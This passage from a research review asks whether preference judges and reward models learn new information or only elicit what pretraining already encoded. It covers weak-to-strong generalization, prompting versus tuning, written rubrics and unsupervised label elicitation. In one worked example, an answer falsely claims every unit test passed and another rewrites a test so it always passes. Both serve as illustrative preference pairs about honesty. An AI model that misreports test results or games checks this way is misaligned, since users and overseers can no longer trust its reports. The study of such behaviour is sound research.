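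No general method can find the shortest program, so Vergara-Browne and colleagues built many and kept the best. Some programs contained a prompt, and others contained a few training examples and the code to tune the model on them. In both cases they used the model to compress the text, so that words to which the model assigned higher probability took up fewer bits. A third kind contained trained LoRA matrices, at up to 16 bits per number. Each program's length also included the Python script that ran it, but not the standard software libraries the script called. Plotting the best score at each length gives a curve of δ against b.

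The programs were very short. On their own, the pretrained models scored between 2.6% and 29.6% on GSM8K. A program of 4,358 bits, about the length of a short paragraph, raised Olmo3-32B's score to 72.2%. In English-to-French translation, a 3,992-bit program raised Olmo3-7B's BLEU score, which measures how closely a translation matches a reference version, from 22.63 to 34.43.

Much of the 4,358-bit mathematics program is routine code. The script for prompting takes up 3,704 bits and the script for tuning on a few examples takes up 2,832. The program used one of these scripts, so at most 1,526 bits were left for anything about mathematics.

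### Good scores are cheap and better ones cost more

The curve helps settle the dispute about rising accuracy. A short program took Olmo3-32B to 72.2% on GSM8K, but the researchers report that reaching 78.4% took a program of about 1.2 million bits, some 275 times as long. Their largest programs brought no substantial further improvement. Zhou and colleagues could therefore be right that a little tuning helps a lot, and Raghavendra and colleagues could be right that more tuning keeps helping, because they were looking at different parts of the same kind of curve.

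Vergara-Browne and colleagues also dispute Chen and colleagues' use of the output layer. They compare the method to probing and see no reason why superficial knowledge must be readable by a linear layer. On GSM8K, training only the output layer of Olmo3-7B gave programs that were longer and less accurate than the best alternatives.

By their measure, the pretrained Olmo3-7B needed a program of about 5 million bits to reach its best score on GSM8K. After post-training, programs longer than about 10,000 bits barely improved the score. Post-training also raised the best score, from 58.4% to 82.8% for a smaller model, SmolLM3. Vergara-Browne and colleagues describe post-training as making it much easier to achieve strong performance that pretraining had already made possible.

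But the short program needed after post-training does not include the information that post-training added to the weights. For the Olmo3 family, post-training used about 45 billion tokens, including training data for the same mathematics benchmark. Vergara-Browne and colleagues acknowledge that this overlap could explain part of the effect. The same problem applies to judges, since a chat model that needs only a one-line prompt to act as a judge has often already been trained on preference pairs.

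The measure has other limits. Every length is an upper bound, since someone may find a shorter program. The researchers tried combining two of their methods, but this did not shorten the programs, and they could not tell whether they were near the minimum or had picked a poor combination. They also had no practical way to find the shortest program that works without a model, so they could not calculate how much information a model contains about a task. They found no principled point at which a program stops being "superficial", so they report the whole curve without setting a cut-off.

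*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) suggests comparing models instead of setting an absolute cut-off. The method tunes a random fraction of a model's parameters for 100 steps, measures every ten steps how well the model has learned a behaviour, and divides the result by what full tuning achieves. It then does the same with control models of similar size that are thought to lack the behaviour. If the first model learns it much more easily than the controls, it probably had a head start. For preferences, a good control would be a model whose pretraining text left out the community whose preferences are being studied.

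### Counting only what the labels add

A program that tunes a judge must contain both the labels and the answers being compared, and the answers are far longer. Two short stories may run to thousands of words, while their label takes at most one bit. Program length is therefore a crude measure of what preference labels contribute.

Excess description length, the measure that Donoway and colleagues propose, leaves the answers out. It starts from a cost for each label, which is the same penalty used to train reward models, measured in bits before the model trains on that label. A label given a 50% chance costs one bit. The measure adds up these costs over the n labels in the training data and subtracts what n new labels would cost the finished model:

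EDL = total cost of the labels during training − n × average cost of a new label afterwards

Suppose two judges each train on 20,000 preference pairs. Both start by guessing, with a loss of one bit per label, and end at 0.6 bits. The first reaches that level after 20 pairs and stays there, so it has absorbed about 20 × 0.4 = 8 bits. The second improves steadily throughout training, so its loss averages 0.8 bits, which is 0.2 above its final loss, and it has absorbed 20,000 × 0.2 = 4,000 bits. The judges are equally good before and after training, but the first seems to have mainly needed help using what it already knew, while the second had a lot to learn.

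Developers can check this, because the calculation needs only the losses from the first pass through the training data and from a test set. The result also depends on the training method, though. With a badly chosen learning rate, the first judge might also take thousands of pairs to improve, and its total would rise even though it had no more to learn from the labels.

### From mathematics to preferences

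Vergara-Browne and colleagues' three main tasks were mathematics, translation and instruction following, none of which involves predicting human preferences. Even for instruction following, they chose rules that a computer can check, such as writing only in lower case, because human raters are expensive and they wanted something more reliable than AI judges. We therefore can't infer from their figures how many bits a preference judge needs.

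Studies of preference data often count pairs instead, but how much information a pair holds depends on how people record it. *ResponseRank* (2025) trains reward models on the strength of each preference as well as its direction. Using agreement between raters to estimate strength, it matched the final score of ordinary training on RewardBench, a test for reward models, with about 30% fewer pairs. Counting pairs would make that tuning look more superficial, even though the model scored just as well.

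A judge's first improvements in accuracy probably also take little information. Telling a story judge that "these readers like surprising endings" might raise it well above chance, while the last few points might depend on thousands of small facts about the forum. Whether tuning is superficial would then depend on how accurate the judge has to be.

But even an improvement that takes very little information to specify may depend on something the model could not have learned from pretraining. Picking one of the 1,024 rules takes only ten bits, far less than the code for a prompting script, but a model pretrained on about 24 terabytes of text, as Olmo3-7B was, could still lack those ten bits.

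The short programs for mathematics and translation show that useful tuning can be very small, which supports the scarcity premise in one respect. But the model may not have already had the information that tuning gave it.

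## Whether prompting replaces fine-tuning as models grow

If the reach premise holds for capable models, the gap between prompting and tuning should close as models improve.

Burns and colleagues at OpenAI produced the best-known evidence that the gap between prompting and fine-tuning closes as models grow. Their December 2023 experiments used base models from the GPT-4 family and were mainly about a different question.

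### A weak supervisor and a strong student

Burns and colleagues wanted to know how people could supervise models more capable than themselves. If a model writes a million lines of complicated code, no rater can reliably say whether it does what the user wanted. They couldn't test this kind of supervision directly, so they used a small language model in place of the human rater and a large one in place of the superhuman model.

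Each experiment used three models. The researchers tuned a small base model, the weak supervisor, on correct labels from one half of a dataset and had it label the other half. They then tuned a large base model, the student, on the supervisor's labels, including the mistaken ones. Finally, they tuned a fresh copy of the large model on correct labels and used its accuracy as the ceiling. They did this for 22 language tasks, chess puzzles, and the human comparisons that OpenAI used to train ChatGPT's reward models.

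They scored each student by the performance gap recovered:

PGR = (student − weak) / (ceiling − weak)

Suppose the supervisor picks the human-preferred answer 60% of the time, the student 61%, and the large model tuned on correct labels 70%. The student has recovered (61 − 60) / (70 − 60), or 10%, of the gap. A student as accurate as its supervisor would score 0%, and one as accurate as the large model tuned on correct labels would score 100%.

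Students beat their supervisors in almost every setting, a result Burns and colleagues call weak-to-strong generalization. On the language tasks, students recovered more than 20% of the gap even with very weak supervisors, and the largest students often recovered more than half. The chess results were less consistent, and some large students tuned on a much weaker model's moves played worse than they had before tuning.

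### Letting the student disagree

A student that learns to match its supervisor's labels may learn the mistakes too. Burns and colleagues therefore tried a confidence loss, which also rewards the student for trusting itself:

loss = (1 − α) × CE(student, supervisor's label) + α × CE(student, student's own verdict)

CE is cross-entropy, a penalty that grows as the student's prediction moves away from the target. The student's own verdict is its current prediction rounded to yes or no. For the largest students, α, the weight on that verdict, rose to 0.75 early in training. If the supervisor gave "yes" a probability of 0.6 and the student's prediction rounded to "no", the combined target for "yes" would be 0.25 × 0.6 + 0.75 × 0, or 0.15. The supervisor's label could therefore shift the target slightly but was unlikely to reverse the student's verdict.

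With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the confidence loss raised the median share of the gap recovered on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. The supervisor's labels were the same with and without the loss, so the extra accuracy came from judgements the student could already make. This is good evidence for the representation premise on these tasks. With smaller students, whose own predictions were less reliable, the method did slightly worse than plain fine-tuning.

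### Five examples against fine-tuning

Burns and colleagues also tried prompting on seven of the language tasks, including science questions, reading comprehension and moral judgements. They compared a zero-shot prompt, a prompt with five correctly labelled examples, and fine-tuning on correct labels. Both prompts did poorly at most model sizes but did far better at the largest, where the five-example prompt became competitive with fine-tuning on many of the tasks.

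The weak supervisor then labeled the five examples in the prompt. With the largest models, prompting with these labels matched or beat plain fine-tuning on weak labels, though fine-tuning with the confidence loss still generally did better.

The prompting comparison did not cover the preference task, so we don't know whether a model prompted with five preference pairs would have matched a reward model tuned on the ChatGPT comparisons.

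Burns and colleagues suspect that exposure in pretraining may also have made prompting look better on the seven tasks, because a prompt should work best when the model already expects that kind of text. In a separate experiment, they tuned vision models that had learned from images without any labels. These models can't take a prompt, but after tuning they did much better than the older network that supplied the labels used to tune them. So tuning can bring out knowledge even when prompting isn't possible.

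Artificial languages help control for prior exposure, since a model is unlikely to have seen them before. *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that larger models had no real advantage on such languages when each model was fine-tuned to its best performance. In most model families, however, larger models learned better from examples in the prompt. Prompting can therefore narrow the gap with fine-tuning as models grow, even on unfamiliar material, but that doesn't make it a substitute for fine-tuning for predicting what people like.

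### Copying the supervisor's mistakes

Weak-to-strong training worked worst on preferences. On the ChatGPT comparisons, students usually recovered about 10% of the performance gap and almost never more than 20%, even when the supervisor was not much smaller than the student.

Part of the trouble was that the student learned to imitate the supervisor's errors. When the supervisor was much smaller, the student's agreement with human raters often rose at first and then fell before the student had seen all the training data once. Stopping at the best moment would have recovered about five more percentage points of the gap, but finding that moment required the correct labels. Larger students copied fewer of the errors than smaller ones did, although all were trained to match the same supervisor's labels.

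Burns and colleagues suggest that weak labels work better when the task is salient to the student, meaning the student readily picks it up from the data. To make a task more salient without labels, they first trained students on relevant text. Earlier research had found that a model trained to continue online reviews comes to represent whether a review is positive. Burns and colleagues similarly trained base models to continue the ChatGPT conversations. They included every answer, even the ones raters liked least, but left out the ratings. They then tuned the models on the weak supervisor's preference labels.

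Extra training on text that didn't show which answers people preferred raised the share of the gap recovered by roughly 10 to 20 percentage points, even against a ceiling model that had received the same training. Combined with stopping at the best moment, it brought the total to 30–40%. The students got more out of equally poor labels after this training, which fits the idea that preference labels partly direct a model to a distinction it can already make, and do so more easily when the distinction stands out.

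The conversations may also have taught the students something, since Burns and colleagues point out that some of the answers came from people or stronger models. The extra training helped models tuned on correct labels too, which raised the ceiling without adding any preference labels. Either the first ceiling didn't reflect all of the model's knowledge, or the conversations added to that knowledge. In both cases, tuning could achieve more than the first ceiling indicated.

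### Nearly closing the gap in 2026

In April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues returned to the problem in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, using a small open chat model with half a billion parameters to supervise an open base model with 4 billion on chat preferences. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods and recovered at most 23% of the gap. They then turned the work over to nine AI agents, which recovered 97% after five more days, according to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers*.

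The agents could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked, so the correct labels influenced which method won. Still, the best method also worked on mathematics and coding problems that the agents had not used to develop it.

A student that gets this close to the ceiling when trained on faulty labels probably already had most of what it would have learned from correct ones. This is the strongest support so far for the representation premise on preferences. It doesn't support the reach premise in the same way, because the student reached that performance through tuning. Wen, Qiu and colleagues included a highly optimised zero-shot prompt among their baselines, and most of the baselines recovered only about 20%.

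One of the agents' methods, which recovered 78%, combined prompting and tuning. It collected the untuned student's verdicts under several prompts, with the answers in both orders, and used them to estimate which of the supervisor's labels were likely wrong. It then corrected those labels and tuned the student on the result. But when the researchers tried the method on Claude Sonnet 4, a far larger model, accuracy on helpfulness preferences rose by only 0.5 points, which could be noise. The model's choices between A and B were too weak to correct many labels. The researchers suspect that they failed to elicit the model's knowledge, since they had asked for a single letter without letting it reason first.

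Other researchers have carried the three-model set-up over to preferences unlike those in the training data, as in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026).

### Knowledge that a probe cannot read yet

When Burns and colleagues used correct labels, linear probes on the large base model reached 72% accuracy, while fine-tuning reached 82%. The researchers then fine-tuned the model on the weak supervisor's labels and trained a new probe on it, again with correct labels. This probe reached 78%.

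Both probes were trained on correct labels, so the difference between them came from the activations. Tuning on faulty labels had changed the activations so that a linear probe could extract the right answer more easily. The probe trained after this tuning was also noticeably more accurate than the verdicts of a student tuned on weak labels, so the student's activations contained more information about the right answer than its verdicts showed.

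Much of what fine-tuning seemed to add may therefore have already been in the base model, in a form that was hard to extract. But the weak labels were right more often than wrong, so the model may also have learned something from them. Either way, whoever built the first probe would have underestimated the model, and the improvement came from changing the model's weights. On human preferences, Mukherjee and Sitaram's probes also did worse than tuning on average.

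### Preference pairs in the prompt

Researchers have since tested prompts on preferences directly. The simplest approach, showing the judge some labelled examples, has worked surprisingly badly. *Aligning Black-box Language Models with Human Judgments* (2025) added one example of each possible label to the prompt, chosen from cases where the human raters agreed. With a few exceptions, this barely improved the models' agreement with people.

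Adding more examples to a prompt doesn't reliably improve performance. On the tasks in *Unveiling the Learning Mind of Language Models* (2025), three examples in the prompt matched tuning on 5,000. But tuning kept improving with more data, while performance dropped sharply when prompts had more than 900 examples.

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found a possible reason in *Using Context Is Not Enough*. They studied reward models trained to take a user's past choices in the prompt and predict the user's next one. They then swapped the "chosen" and "rejected" labels on those past choices, so that the prompt described someone with the opposite tastes. The models still kept about 86% of their originally correct predictions. They did use the examples, since on one dataset including them raised a Qwen model's accuracy in training from 48% to 97%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the models relied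 on clues other than the labels, such as the topics of the user's earlier questions.

Their alternative writes each pair into a small part of the model's weights, W:

new W = W + η v k₊ᵀ − η v k₋ᵀ

Here k₊ and k₋ are lists of activations from the end of the preferred and rejected answers, v is a direction associated with high reward, and η sets the size of the step. The update raises the scores of answers whose activations resemble those of the preferred answer and lowers the scores of answers whose activations resemble those of the rejected one. Swapping the labels swaps the plus and minus signs, so the update follows the user's stated preference directly. This method beat earlier ones by up to 5.85 percentage points. Even when a prompt contains all the information in a set of preference labels, it can be a poor way to get the model to use that information.

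### Written criteria

Prompts do better when a person or another model first works out what the labels have in common. Xie, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *From Implicit Weights to Explicit Rubrics*, had a language model turn human preference pairs into a list of criteria. For each pair, it proposed criteria that would explain the label, checked whether a judge using them picked the preferred answer, and revised them if not. The researchers kept criteria that overlapped little with each other. After 70 pairs, new pairs mostly produced criteria that were already on the list.

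The table gives each judge's average accuracy on four benchmarks covering chat, reasoning, code and safety.

| Judge | No examples | Five examples | Criteria from 70 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 81.8% | 79.3% | 84.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 82.5% | 81.5% | 86.3% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 86.3% | 85.2% | 88.9% |

A reward model built on the same Qwen3-8B and tuned on 26 million pairs averaged 82.0%, lower than the judge whose prompt was based on 70 pairs. Part of the prompted judge's lead may come from extra computation, since it works best when it judges each pair several times and takes a vote.

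But the best judge in the comparison was a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, tuned on 40 million pairs. It averaged 90.9%, ahead of Claude 4 Sonnet prompted with the written criteria. Xie and colleagues count that Llama model among the weaker ones to prompt, so a model's skill as a prompted judge was a poor predictor of how well it could judge after tuning.

*Open Rubric System* (2026) also reports better results with written criteria. A prompted model with 235 billion parameters averaged 89.4, against 84.3 for the strongest open reward model in its comparison. Those models differ greatly in size, but the judge using written criteria also scored higher when both judges used Qwen3-8B.

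In many of these benchmark pairs, one answer is objectively better, for example because its code works, so a careful judge can identify it without knowing much about people's tastes. Optimised prompts also do well on other checkable tasks. In *GEPA* (2025), they beat reinforcement learning of the model's weights on every benchmark except a set of competition mathematics problems.

In *Towards Spec Learning*, Krishnan, Goyal and Savelka (2026) turned 20 preference pairs into written instructions for a model. They compared this with tuning the same model on about 1,000 pairs using direct preference optimization, which trains the model on the pairs without a separate reward model. Across seven datasets, an AI judge preferred the answers written under the instructions about 70% of the time. But the instructions did poorly on a dataset of general requests for help, scoring 0.55, barely above chance,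 while tuning scored 0.70. They attribute the low score to the variety of the requests, because preferences across them can't be summarized in a few rules.

They also gave the criteria to a judge and tested it on new pairs. Its accuracy at picking secure code over vulnerable code rose from 45.0% to 66.7%, but its accuracy on technical answers from Stack Exchange fell from 74.0% to 69.0%. Written criteria can evidently make a judge agree less with people's preferences, even when the criteria come from people's choices.

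### Tastes that are hard to put into words

Creative writing is a harder test for prompts, because there is usually no correct answer. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) tested 14 language models as zero-shot judges of writing. They averaged 53.9% and tuned reward models averaged 58.2%, both low scores. The gap between the best of each type was wider in English, where a prompted model scored 68.7% and a reward model with only 7 billion parameters scored 81.8%. Tuned judges also did better in Fein and colleagues' test on Reddit stories, though by five points. Better prompts might have narrowed either gap.

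In *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested written criteria under much more favourable conditions. They collected 42 tasks from records of real decisions, such as which software changes a project accepted, which papers won prizes and which stories readers upvoted. For each task, they used several methods to discover criteria from labelled examples. A language model scored every text on the criteria, and a second model learned from the labels how to combine the scores. They compared this approach with a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, tuned directly on the texts.

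They report AUC, the chance that a judge gives a higher score to a randomly chosen text that people liked than to one they didn't. Guessing gives 0.5. On Reddit story upvotes, the criteria reached 0.665 and the tuned model 0.792, so the criteria captured

(0.665 − 0.5) / (0.792 − 0.5) ≈ 57%

of what the tuned model could predict. Going from eight criteria to 144 had raised their AUC only from 0.607 to 0.665, and the researchers estimate that finding every remaining one would bring it to 0.668.

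Criteria did better in other fields. They captured around 85% or more of the predictable preference in coding, mathematics, journalism and law, though less on some individual tasks. In humour, creative writing and peer review, they captured between 61% and 85%. They also captured more when experts had picked the winners than when a crowd had voted. For lists of the best stories, they did as well as the tuned model. The combined taste of thousands of readers may therefore be harder for criteria to capture than preferences about fiction in general.

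A tuned model can exploit clues that have nothing to do with quality, such as signs of when someone posted a story. When Spangher and colleagues searched for such clues and corrected for them, the advantage of tuning shrank but did not disappear.

Burns and colleagues conjecture that exposure in pretraining makes prompting look better than it otherwise would. If so, criteria should fall further behind tuning on texts too recent for the base model to have seen. Spangher and colleagues found no such difference on the five tasks with enough recent texts. Criteria also did no better in fields whose vocabulary is more common in a large pretraining corpus. For preferences, at least, this kind of exposure doesn't seem to explain how well prompting compares with tuning.

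### Whether the gap on preferences is closing

Larger models judge better when prompted. In Xie and colleagues' comparison, accuracy with criteria from the same 70 pairs rose from 84.6% for Qwen3-8B to 88.9% for Claude 4 Sonnet. But neither this comparison nor the one on Reddit stories included a tuned Claude.

Spangher and colleagues extrapolated from models of different sizes to estimate how much written criteria would gain from a better judge. They found that an ideal judge would raise AUC by at most 0.031 on any task, and that perfecting the wording of the criteria would add at most 0.05. Even with both improvements, the criteria would still score below the tuned model. The extrapolation could miss abilities that appear only in much stronger models, and the test covers written criteria rather than every possible prompt. But the results give no sign that model growth alone will close the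 gap on crowd tastes.

The choice also depends on how many labels developers have. *Interaction-as-a-Judge* (2026), which studies judges of computer-generated websites, notes that prompting lets developers use the strongest available models without training. It adds that a reward model tuned on enough examples from the same field can be more accurate and cheaper to run.

In 2023, Burns and colleagues prompted and tuned the same models at a range of sizes on seven language tasks, but none of these studies does the same for human preferences. The claim that prompting catches up with tuning on preferences is still based mostly on tasks where one answer is objectively better.

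## Training a preference judge without human labels

If a base model already represents what people prefer, it should be able to label preference pairs itself and become a good judge by training on its own labels. Wen and colleagues tried this in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, using base models to rule out help from earlier post-training on human feedback.

Training a judge without human labels tests the representation premise more strictly than tuning on human labels does. The model's labels depend on its weights, the unlabelled answers, a short description of the task, a rule against contradictions and some random numbers, none of which contains a rater's choice. If the resulting judge agrees with people more often than chance, that agreement must have another source, and pretraining is the obvious one.

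### Labels that predict one another

The method, internal coherence maximization (ICM), turns each preference pair into two statements, "A is better than B" and "B is better than A", and looks for the best way to mark every statement true or false.

ICM judges a set of labels partly by its mutual predictability. To measure this, it hides one label, shows the model all the other labelled statements in a prompt, and records the probability the model gives to the hidden label. It does this for every label and adds up the logarithms:

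P(D) = Σ log p(yᵢ | xᵢ, all the other labelled statements)

D is the whole labelled set, xᵢ is a statement and yᵢ is its label. P(D) is high when the labels follow a pattern the model recognises. If most of the labels favour clear answers and one favours a confusing answer, the model will give that label a low probability.

ICM also counts logical contradictions, I(D). Two opposite statements about the same pair can't both be true. In mathematics, two solutions with different final answers can't both be correct. The overall score combines the two measures:

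U(D) = α × P(D) − I(D)

The constant α sets the weight on predictability, and Wen and colleagues start with a value of 50.

### Four statements about honesty and unit tests

Wen and colleagues illustrate the score with four statements about honesty and unit tests, which are small automatic checks that a program works. The version below is simplified and uses invented probabilities.

One user asks whether a program works. Answer A claims that every unit test passed, although one failed, and answer B reports the failure. Another user asks for a bug fix. Answer C rewrites the unit test so that it always passes, and answer D repairs the bug. This gives four statements:

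1. A is better than B.
2. B is better than A.
3. C is better than D.
4. D is better than C.

There are 16 ways to label them. The table scores four, using natural logarithms.

| Labels for statements 1 to 4 | Probability of each label, given the others | P(D) | I(D) | U(D) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False, True, False, True | 0.90 | −0.42 | 0 | −21 |
| True, False, True, False | 0.60 | −2.04 | 0 | −102 |
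| False, True, True, False | 0.30 | −4.82 | 0 | −241 |
| True, True, True, True | 0.95 | −0.21 | 4 | −14 |

The labels in the top row favour honesty both times, so each one helps the model predict the others. This is the final labelling in Wen and colleagues' example. Labels that favour cheating both times are just as consistent, but they clash with what people usually mean by "better", so the model assigns them a lower probability. Labels that favour honesty once and cheating once follow no obvious pattern.

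The bottom row shows a weakness in the formula. After seeing only "True" labels, a model predicts another "True", so these labels are the most predictable. The formula counts their two contradictions in both orders, but the resulting penalty of 4 is too small to matter when α is 50. Wen and colleagues found that maximising U alone left many contradictions, so their search also repairs them directly. Without the consistency rule, ICM almost always gave every Alpaca statement the same label.

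### Searching for the labels

With 2,048 training statements, there are far too many possible labellings to try. ICM starts by giving random labels to eight statements, then repeats these steps:

1. Pick a statement, preferably one whose opposite already has a label.
2. Give it the label that the model finds most likely in view of the other labels.
3. If this creates a contradiction, try the consistent combinations and choose the one with the highest U.
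4. Keep the change if U rises. If U falls, keep the change with probability exp(Δ/T), where Δ is the change in U and T is a "temperature" that drops during the search.

Accepting some bad changes early helps the search recover from poor starting labels. T begins at 10, so a change that lowers U by 5 has a 61% chance of being accepted. By the thousandth step, T is about 1.3 and the chance is 2%. The search can also return to a statement and change its label. When Wen and colleagues made all the starting labels wrong in a test on TruthfulQA, final accuracy fell only moderately.

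Once the search is over, the base model trains on the finished labels and judges new statements.

### Nearly as good as correct labels

Wen and colleagues compared ICM's labels with the labels that came with each dataset and with labels from GPT-4o, which voted ten times on each item. Alpaca contains pairs of answers to users' requests. In the GSM8K task, the model judges whether a solution is correct. In the author gender task, it guesses which of two blog posts a man wrote.

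| Task | ICM labels | Dataset labels | GPT-4o labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca preferences | 68.0% | 65.5% (human votes) | 65.2% |
| TruthfulQA | 90.9% | 92.0% (correct answers) | 81.9% |
| GSM8K | 77.0% | 78.1% (correct answers) | 75.1% |
| Author gender | 79.7% | 80.5% (correct answers) | 77.0% |

On the three tasks with correct answers, training on the model's own labels worked almost as well as training on the correct ones. The model reached 80% accuracy on the gender task, while the five people Wen and colleagues hired were right about 60% of the time on the test posts and 53.8% on the training posts. Their labels could hardly have taught the model to do so well.

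The TruthfulQA figure is probably too high. *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, a January 2026 follow-up by Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues, points out that the consistency rule used to get it relies on the correct labels. The rule forces two answers to the same question to share a label if both are true or both are false. One question asks for the biggest European city that doesn't host its national government, and the answers include London, Rome, Moscow and Saint Petersburg. All four are labelled false, so a model that knows London is a capital can mark Saint Petersburg wrong without knowing its size. The leak can't explain the whole result, though, since Wen and colleagues found that ICM did only moderately worse on TruthfulQA without the rule.

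### What it means to beat human labels

Alpaca is the only one of the four tasks that is about preferences, and the only one where ICM did better than the dataset's own labels. But the human labels were at a disadvantage, because each training label came from one person, while each test label was the majority vote of four.

*AlpacaFarm* (2023), which simulates human feedback on Alpaca data, found that one person agreed with the majority vote of three others about 66% of the time. If the training votes were equally noisy and their errors were random, each would provide at most 0.075 bits about the majority view, and all 2,048 would provide at most about 150 bits. That is enough to choose among judgements the model can already make, but very little for learning to make new ones.

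A judge trained on ICM's labels predicted a panel's verdicts better than one trained on about 2,000 individual votes. A judge trained on majority votes might have beaten both. The lead was also small, at 2.5 points, or about 23 of the 933 test items.

The representation premise requires only that the model agree with people without having learned from their labels, so none of this weakens the case for it. By *AlpacaFarm*'s measure, a judge that scores 68.0% agrees with the majority about as often as an individual person does.

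### Mistakes that do little harm

To test whether any fairly accurate labels would be enough for these tasks, Wen and colleagues took the correct labels and flipped some at random until they were only as accurate as ICM's. Llama models given these labels as examples did substantially worse than models given ICM's labels.

Wen and colleagues suspect that ICM's labels fit the model's own understanding of the task better than labels with random errors do. If so, most of ICM's errors would be ones the model would have made anyway, whereas a random error contradicts the pattern in the other examples. In Burns and colleagues' weak-to-strong experiments, the errors came from a less capable model, and the stronger models partly learned to copy them.

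The control also shows that ICM cannot detect a mistake that fits everything else the model has learned, because ICM measures only coherence. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) puts this limit in mathematical terms by treating ICM and similar methods as searches for behaviour that is jointly likely under the pretrained model. It proves that such a search succeeds when the pretrained model closely approximates the process that generated the data. For preferences, this means that the model's predictions of what people like must already be roughly right.

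### Why simply asking failed

Before this training, the base models scored only about 50% on Alpaca, 60% on TruthfulQA and 48% on GSM8K when asked directly. If there is a limit to what elicitation can achieve, it must be well above these zero-shot scores.

Shrivastava and colleagues found that part of the failure came from a space accidentally left at the end of the prompts. Llama models usually treat a space as the beginning of the next word, so they tend to follow a space at the end of a prompt with a number. Given "The capital of France is" with a space after it, the model continued with a distance from Spain. Removing the space improved zero-shot accuracy slightly. On author gender, the researchers got about 75% accuracy by asking the model, compared with about 65% in the original study, and they think the prompt format may be part of the reason. Many correctly labelled examples raised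 accuracy only to 78%.

A model can also have a preference that doesn't show in its true-or-false judgments. Suppose it gives "A is better than B" a 0.8 probability of being true and "B is better than A" a 0.7 probability. It will call both statements true and get one of them right, for an accuracy of 50%. But it gives the first statement a higher probability, so it favours A.

Shrivastava and colleagues used such differences to label training data. For each Alpaca pair, they marked the more likely statement true and the other false, and they used a similar rule for GSM8K. They labelled 512 examples this way, fine-tuned the model on them, and repeated the process on new batches with the updated model. On both datasets, this almost matched fine-tuning on the datasets' own labels. Tuning on a single set of labels from the untuned model worked significantly worse. Part of the gain therefore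 came from relabelling as the model changed, so the result doesn't show that using the untuned model's scores alone would have been enough.

Even randomly labelled examples improved the model's accuracy. On Alpaca, one such example brought it within a point of its accuracy with correctly labelled ones. Random labels contain no information about what people prefer, so the example can only have helped by showing the model what kind of task it was facing. Across the datasets, two randomly labelled examples closed between 53% and 93% of the gap between giving the model no examples and giving it many correctly labelled ones. Correct labels mattered more on GSM8K, where accuracy stalled at about 61% with random labels but reached about 68% with correct ones.

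### Repeated few-shot labelling

These results suggested a much simpler method than ICM. Shrivastava and colleagues asked the model to label a batch of examples with no help. They put eight of those examples, half labelled true and half false, into a prompt and had the model label a new batch. They then filled a longer prompt with labelled examples from that batch and repeated the process. After each round, they corrected any contradictory labels.

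This closed 83–100% of the gap between zero-shot prompting and prompting with many correct labels. A version that fine-tuned the model on its own labels closed 91–99% of the gap between the untuned model and one fine-tuned on correct labels.

Repeated few-shot labelling also took far less compute than ICM. Each time ICM tries a new label, it has to recheck every label already assigned, so labelling n statements takes at least about n²/2 runs of the model. That is about 33,000 runs for 256 statements and 2.1 million for 2,048. On Llama 3.1 70B, ICM took hours to label 256 examples, while repeated few-shot labelling took about 40 minutes to label 1,000.

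Shrivastava and colleagues had trouble reproducing ICM, even though they ran the published code with settings the original researchers confirmed. On Alpaca, label accuracy climbed to about 75%, then collapsed to about 46% before the search had labelled 256 examples. Without correct labels to check against, a user wouldn't know when to stop the search. ICM's exact figures are therefore less certain than the general finding, which the simpler method supports independently.

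The datasets also suited label-free methods. ICM did no better than chance when the "preferred" poems were simply those that mentioned the sun. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) reports that such methods get worse when another feature of the text is more salient than the one researchers want.

### Moral judgements and the opinions of groups

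*Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei, 2026) applied ICM to moral judgements, using four open base models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. One test used 2,024 everyday judgements, such as whether it is polite to quit a job without notice, from Norm Bank, a collection of crowdsourced moral opinions. ICM's labels were at least 81% accurate with every model, and were more accurate than the answers the base models or their chat versions gave when asked.

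On ETHICS, a benchmark divided by type of moral reasoning, ICM raised Llama 3.1 8B from 65% to 86% on commonsense morality, but only from 52% to 60% on utilitarian questions about which of two experiences is more pleasant. In one utilitarian question, a person plays hide and seek with a younger brother, who either giggles every time he is caught or gets tired enough to nap without whining. Many people have written down the verdicts that the commonsense questions call for, but few have written down such fine comparisons.

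The models fine-tuned on ICM labels did about as well as those fine-tuned on human labels. The two results aren't fully comparable, because the human labels were used to fine-tune chat models and the ICM labels were used to fine-tune base models.

Alizadeh and colleagues also tested 8,094 statements about the rights of different groups, such as whether poor people have the right to own property. ICM's labels were wrong 4.1% of the time. Zero-shot prompting was wrong 11.97% of the time with the base models and 9.85% with the chat models, so post-training removed far fewer errors than ICM did without human labels.

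These benchmarks favour questions on which people agree. ETHICS excludes ambiguous cases, often by requiring four out of five raters to give the same answer. A model could do well on them by learning widely shared norms from pretraining text, so a high score doesn't show that it knows what people prefer when they disagree.

A 2026 thesis from George Washington University, *Internal Coherence Maximization for Unsupervised Persona-Conditioned Value Specification in Pluralistic Alignment*, comes closer to testing what happens when people disagree. It used ICM to label examples of what particular groups think, then put the examples in a prompt. On OpinionQA, a set of survey questions, the model predicted groups' answers with 81.93% accuracy, compared with 81.03% when the examples had the correct labels. On a second dataset, the figures were 77.37% and 77.97%. If base models represent several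 groups' opinions at once, naming a group may be enough to elicit that group's opinions.

### Making one answer worse on purpose

Developers can also avoid human labels by making a good answer worse and training a judge to prefer the original. Li, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*, did this with image captions from the web. They changed one detail, such as "red" to "blue" in "two brown horses beside a red fence". Then they trained a linear probe on the activations of a vision-language model, which processes images and text, to score the original caption higher than the altered one.

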